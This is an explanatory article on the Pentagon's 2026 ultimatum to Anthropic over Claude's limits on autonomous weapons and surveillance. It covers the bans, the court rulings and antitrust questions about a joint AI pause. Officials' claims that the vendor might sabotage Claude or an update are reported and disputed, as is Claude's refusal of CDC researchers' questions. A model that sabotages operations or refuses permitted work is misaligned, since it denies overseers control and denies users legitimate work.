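In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that legislators had not written existing law with AI in mind, and Anthropic feared that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

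Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said many other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems, and stop other agencies and military contractors from working with it. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct companies to supply goods for national defence, and force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits.

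The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude endangered national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. Neither was yet an order, so Anthropic could refuse without disobeying one, and Amodei did so publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

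### The ban and the boycott

At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Several agencies began cutting Anthropic off that day.

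Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk under two laws on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a contract.

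More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the measures. One partner switched to a rival's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that, if the measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars overall in 2026. Because the government had put pressure on companies outside the dispute, refusal cost Anthropic far more than a lost contract.

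OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. It said its technical safeguards and security-cleared staff would help enforce these limits. In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that these safeguards were "safety theater". The value of the contract's restrictions depends heavily on their wording, because a ban on unlawful surveillance adds nothing where the law already permits the surveillance. Google accepted "any lawful purpose" for its Gemini models that spring. Anthropic's refusal therefore limited only the Pentagon's use of Claude, since the military had other AI suppliers.

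### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's boycott and one of the designations. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave more weight to the military's control over its AI supply during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses.

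Anthropic won the first case in August and lost the second in September.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Supplier must have a hostile motive | Yes | No |
| Court's view of why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
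| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation upheld, two votes to one |
| Designation in force in December 2026 | No | Yes, for Defense Department contracts |

By the summer the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and said its real fear was that the company would sabotage an update. Judge Lin found no evidence for this. She ruled that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She treated Michael's friendly email and the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about using Mythos, a newer model, as evidence against the officials. But she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

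In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority applied the broader law, which covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product in a way that disrupts its function. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a report on the conservative news site RedState, quotes the judges as saying that they did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". But they reasoned that the company was deliberately manipulating how Claude worked by training it to refuse some tasks.

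According to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on the government's statement that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Both points look weaker in the California record. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. An unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but the record doesn't show why, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

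The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It also found that the department had skipped required procedures but this made no difference, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, as she thought this law, like the other one, applied only to malicious conduct.

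Under these rulings, a company that refuses but says nothing in public can hardly claim that officials punished it for speaking. Speaking out strengthens that claim but may provoke the punishment, and a court may still decide that the dispute was only about a contract.

### Who should decide what the military may do

The government argued that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. The military has to obey laws and its own rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and elected leaders answer to voters, while Amodei answers to neither voters nor soldiers. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander under attack could not wait for that. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more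 generally that a vendor's power to withhold vital technology is a risk even if the vendor means no harm.

Anthropic said it had never tried to choose the military's operations. It was declining to sell a product for uses it thought unsafe, and it had offered to help the Pentagon stop using the product. A government's promise to stay within the law is less reassuring when officials interpret the law in secret. In 2004, Justice Department leaders threatened to resign over a surveillance programme that officials had repeatedly certified as lawful.

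Anthropic's case seems strongest on autonomous weapons, because it trained Claude and has evidence about how often the model makes mistakes. Its case on surveillance rests more on a political judgement that the law is out of date, which elected legislators are better placed to make. The government's argument is a good reason to let the Pentagon buy elsewhere, but it does little to justify stopping a defence contractor from using Claude for unrelated work. Judge Lin found that the law gave Hegseth no power to do that.

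### The position in December 2026

The D.C. Circuit upheld one of the two designations, so the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic from its contracts and direct its contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. A permanent injunction still blocked the other designation and the wider bans, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that a single government win was enough to leave contractors at risk.

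On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that developers could not keep their safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

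On 18 November, the government urged the D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. No decision on the request had been made public by early December.

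Anthropic had by then kept both limits for more than nine months after the ultimatum. A judge had suspended most of the measures within four weeks, before many customers had left, and most of Anthropic's customers were not government agencies. Few organisations could count on the same help. A small supplier that sold only to the Pentagon might have run out of money before the first ruling.

### What staff at rival companies achieved

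Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors raised no such concerns. Just before the deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", to counter this tactic. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, and that this could work only if people did not know where the others stood, so the letter was meant to create common knowledge across rival firms. By 27 February more than 300 Google employees and 60 OpenAI employees had signed, and hundreds more followed. Organisers checked that signers worked where they said they did but let them keep their names private.

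The letter's signers asked their leaders to stand together and refuse the same two uses, but both companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. The letter showed that many employees shared Anthropic's objections, but nobody had promised to stop work or resign if the leaders accepted. Executives could not tell how many would do so, and some may have guessed that few would. Some Google DeepMind staff later sought a union instead.

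Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders offer a court information or arguments. In California, 38 people who worked on AI told the court that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. Judge Lin cited them in her ruling, but the brief mainly supported a point the government had not disputed, that its measures could silence people. The Clearinghouse docket shows that staff of the two companies also filed a brief in Washington, where Anthropic lost.

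The brief may also have helped because its signers worked for companies that stood to gain customers if the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. Officials therefore could not easily dismiss their concerns as one supplier's bargaining position.

### Competition law and a joint slowdown

Employees can publicly urge rival companies to refuse together, but the companies may break the law by agreeing to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to reject the Pentagon's terms, the government could have accused them of an illegal boycott. If they agreed not to train larger models until spring, customers could sue them for keeping better products off the market.

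Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had stopped its members from competing on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and the engineers could not escape the law by claiming that competition was dangerous. An AI pause would not fix prices, so a court might examine it more carefully before condemning it. But companies that defended a pause by saying that competing to develop AI was unsafe would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

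European Union competition law expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal standard. An agreement between AI companies on a safety stop would differ in that it would hold back a technology that might cause harm, rather than one that would have reduced it. EU law can exempt an agreement that improves products or technical progress, if consumers share the benefits and the restriction is necessary. In a 2021 article on AI and antitrust, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield warned that some forms of cooperation on safety could create legal problems unless companies designed them carefully.

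Lawyers generally see little difficulty if each company decides for itself whether to pause. Anthropic can pause, publish its reasons and hope that OpenAI follows, and OpenAI can follow without breaking the law. The risk begins when their executives exchange private assurances. Even a public offer to pause if rivals do the same carries some risk, because American regulators sometimes treat an invitation to collude as an offence.

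Rivals may also jointly ask the government for a law that would restrain them all. The Supreme Court has protected such lobbying since 1961, and the "Pacing the Frontier" statement asked for this kind of government help. Companies can usually share information about attacks and safety failures. In 2014 the US competition authorities said properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to cause problems. Release dates and training plans are much riskier to share, because rivals could use them to coordinate.

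A shared auditor could reduce direct contact between rivals. In a 2023 paper on coordinated pausing, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett discuss a scheme in which several developers sign separate contracts with the same auditor and pause when its tests reveal dangerous capabilities. Courts can still find an illegal agreement if competitors coordinate through a go-between, so the auditor would have to apply its safety test to each company separately and keep their commercial plans confidential.

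Before acting together, companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan. A favourable answer offers some reassurance but does not stop private lawsuits. Staff have a separate exemption when they act together over their own working conditions, though it may not cover them if they work with their employers to restrict what the companies sell.

Governments can also give firmer protection. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors to deal with threats to national defence, and companies that follow these agreements have a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020, officials used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Nobody has tested whether the act could cover a pause in AI training, and companies would need approval from the government that threatened to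 use the act against Anthropic.
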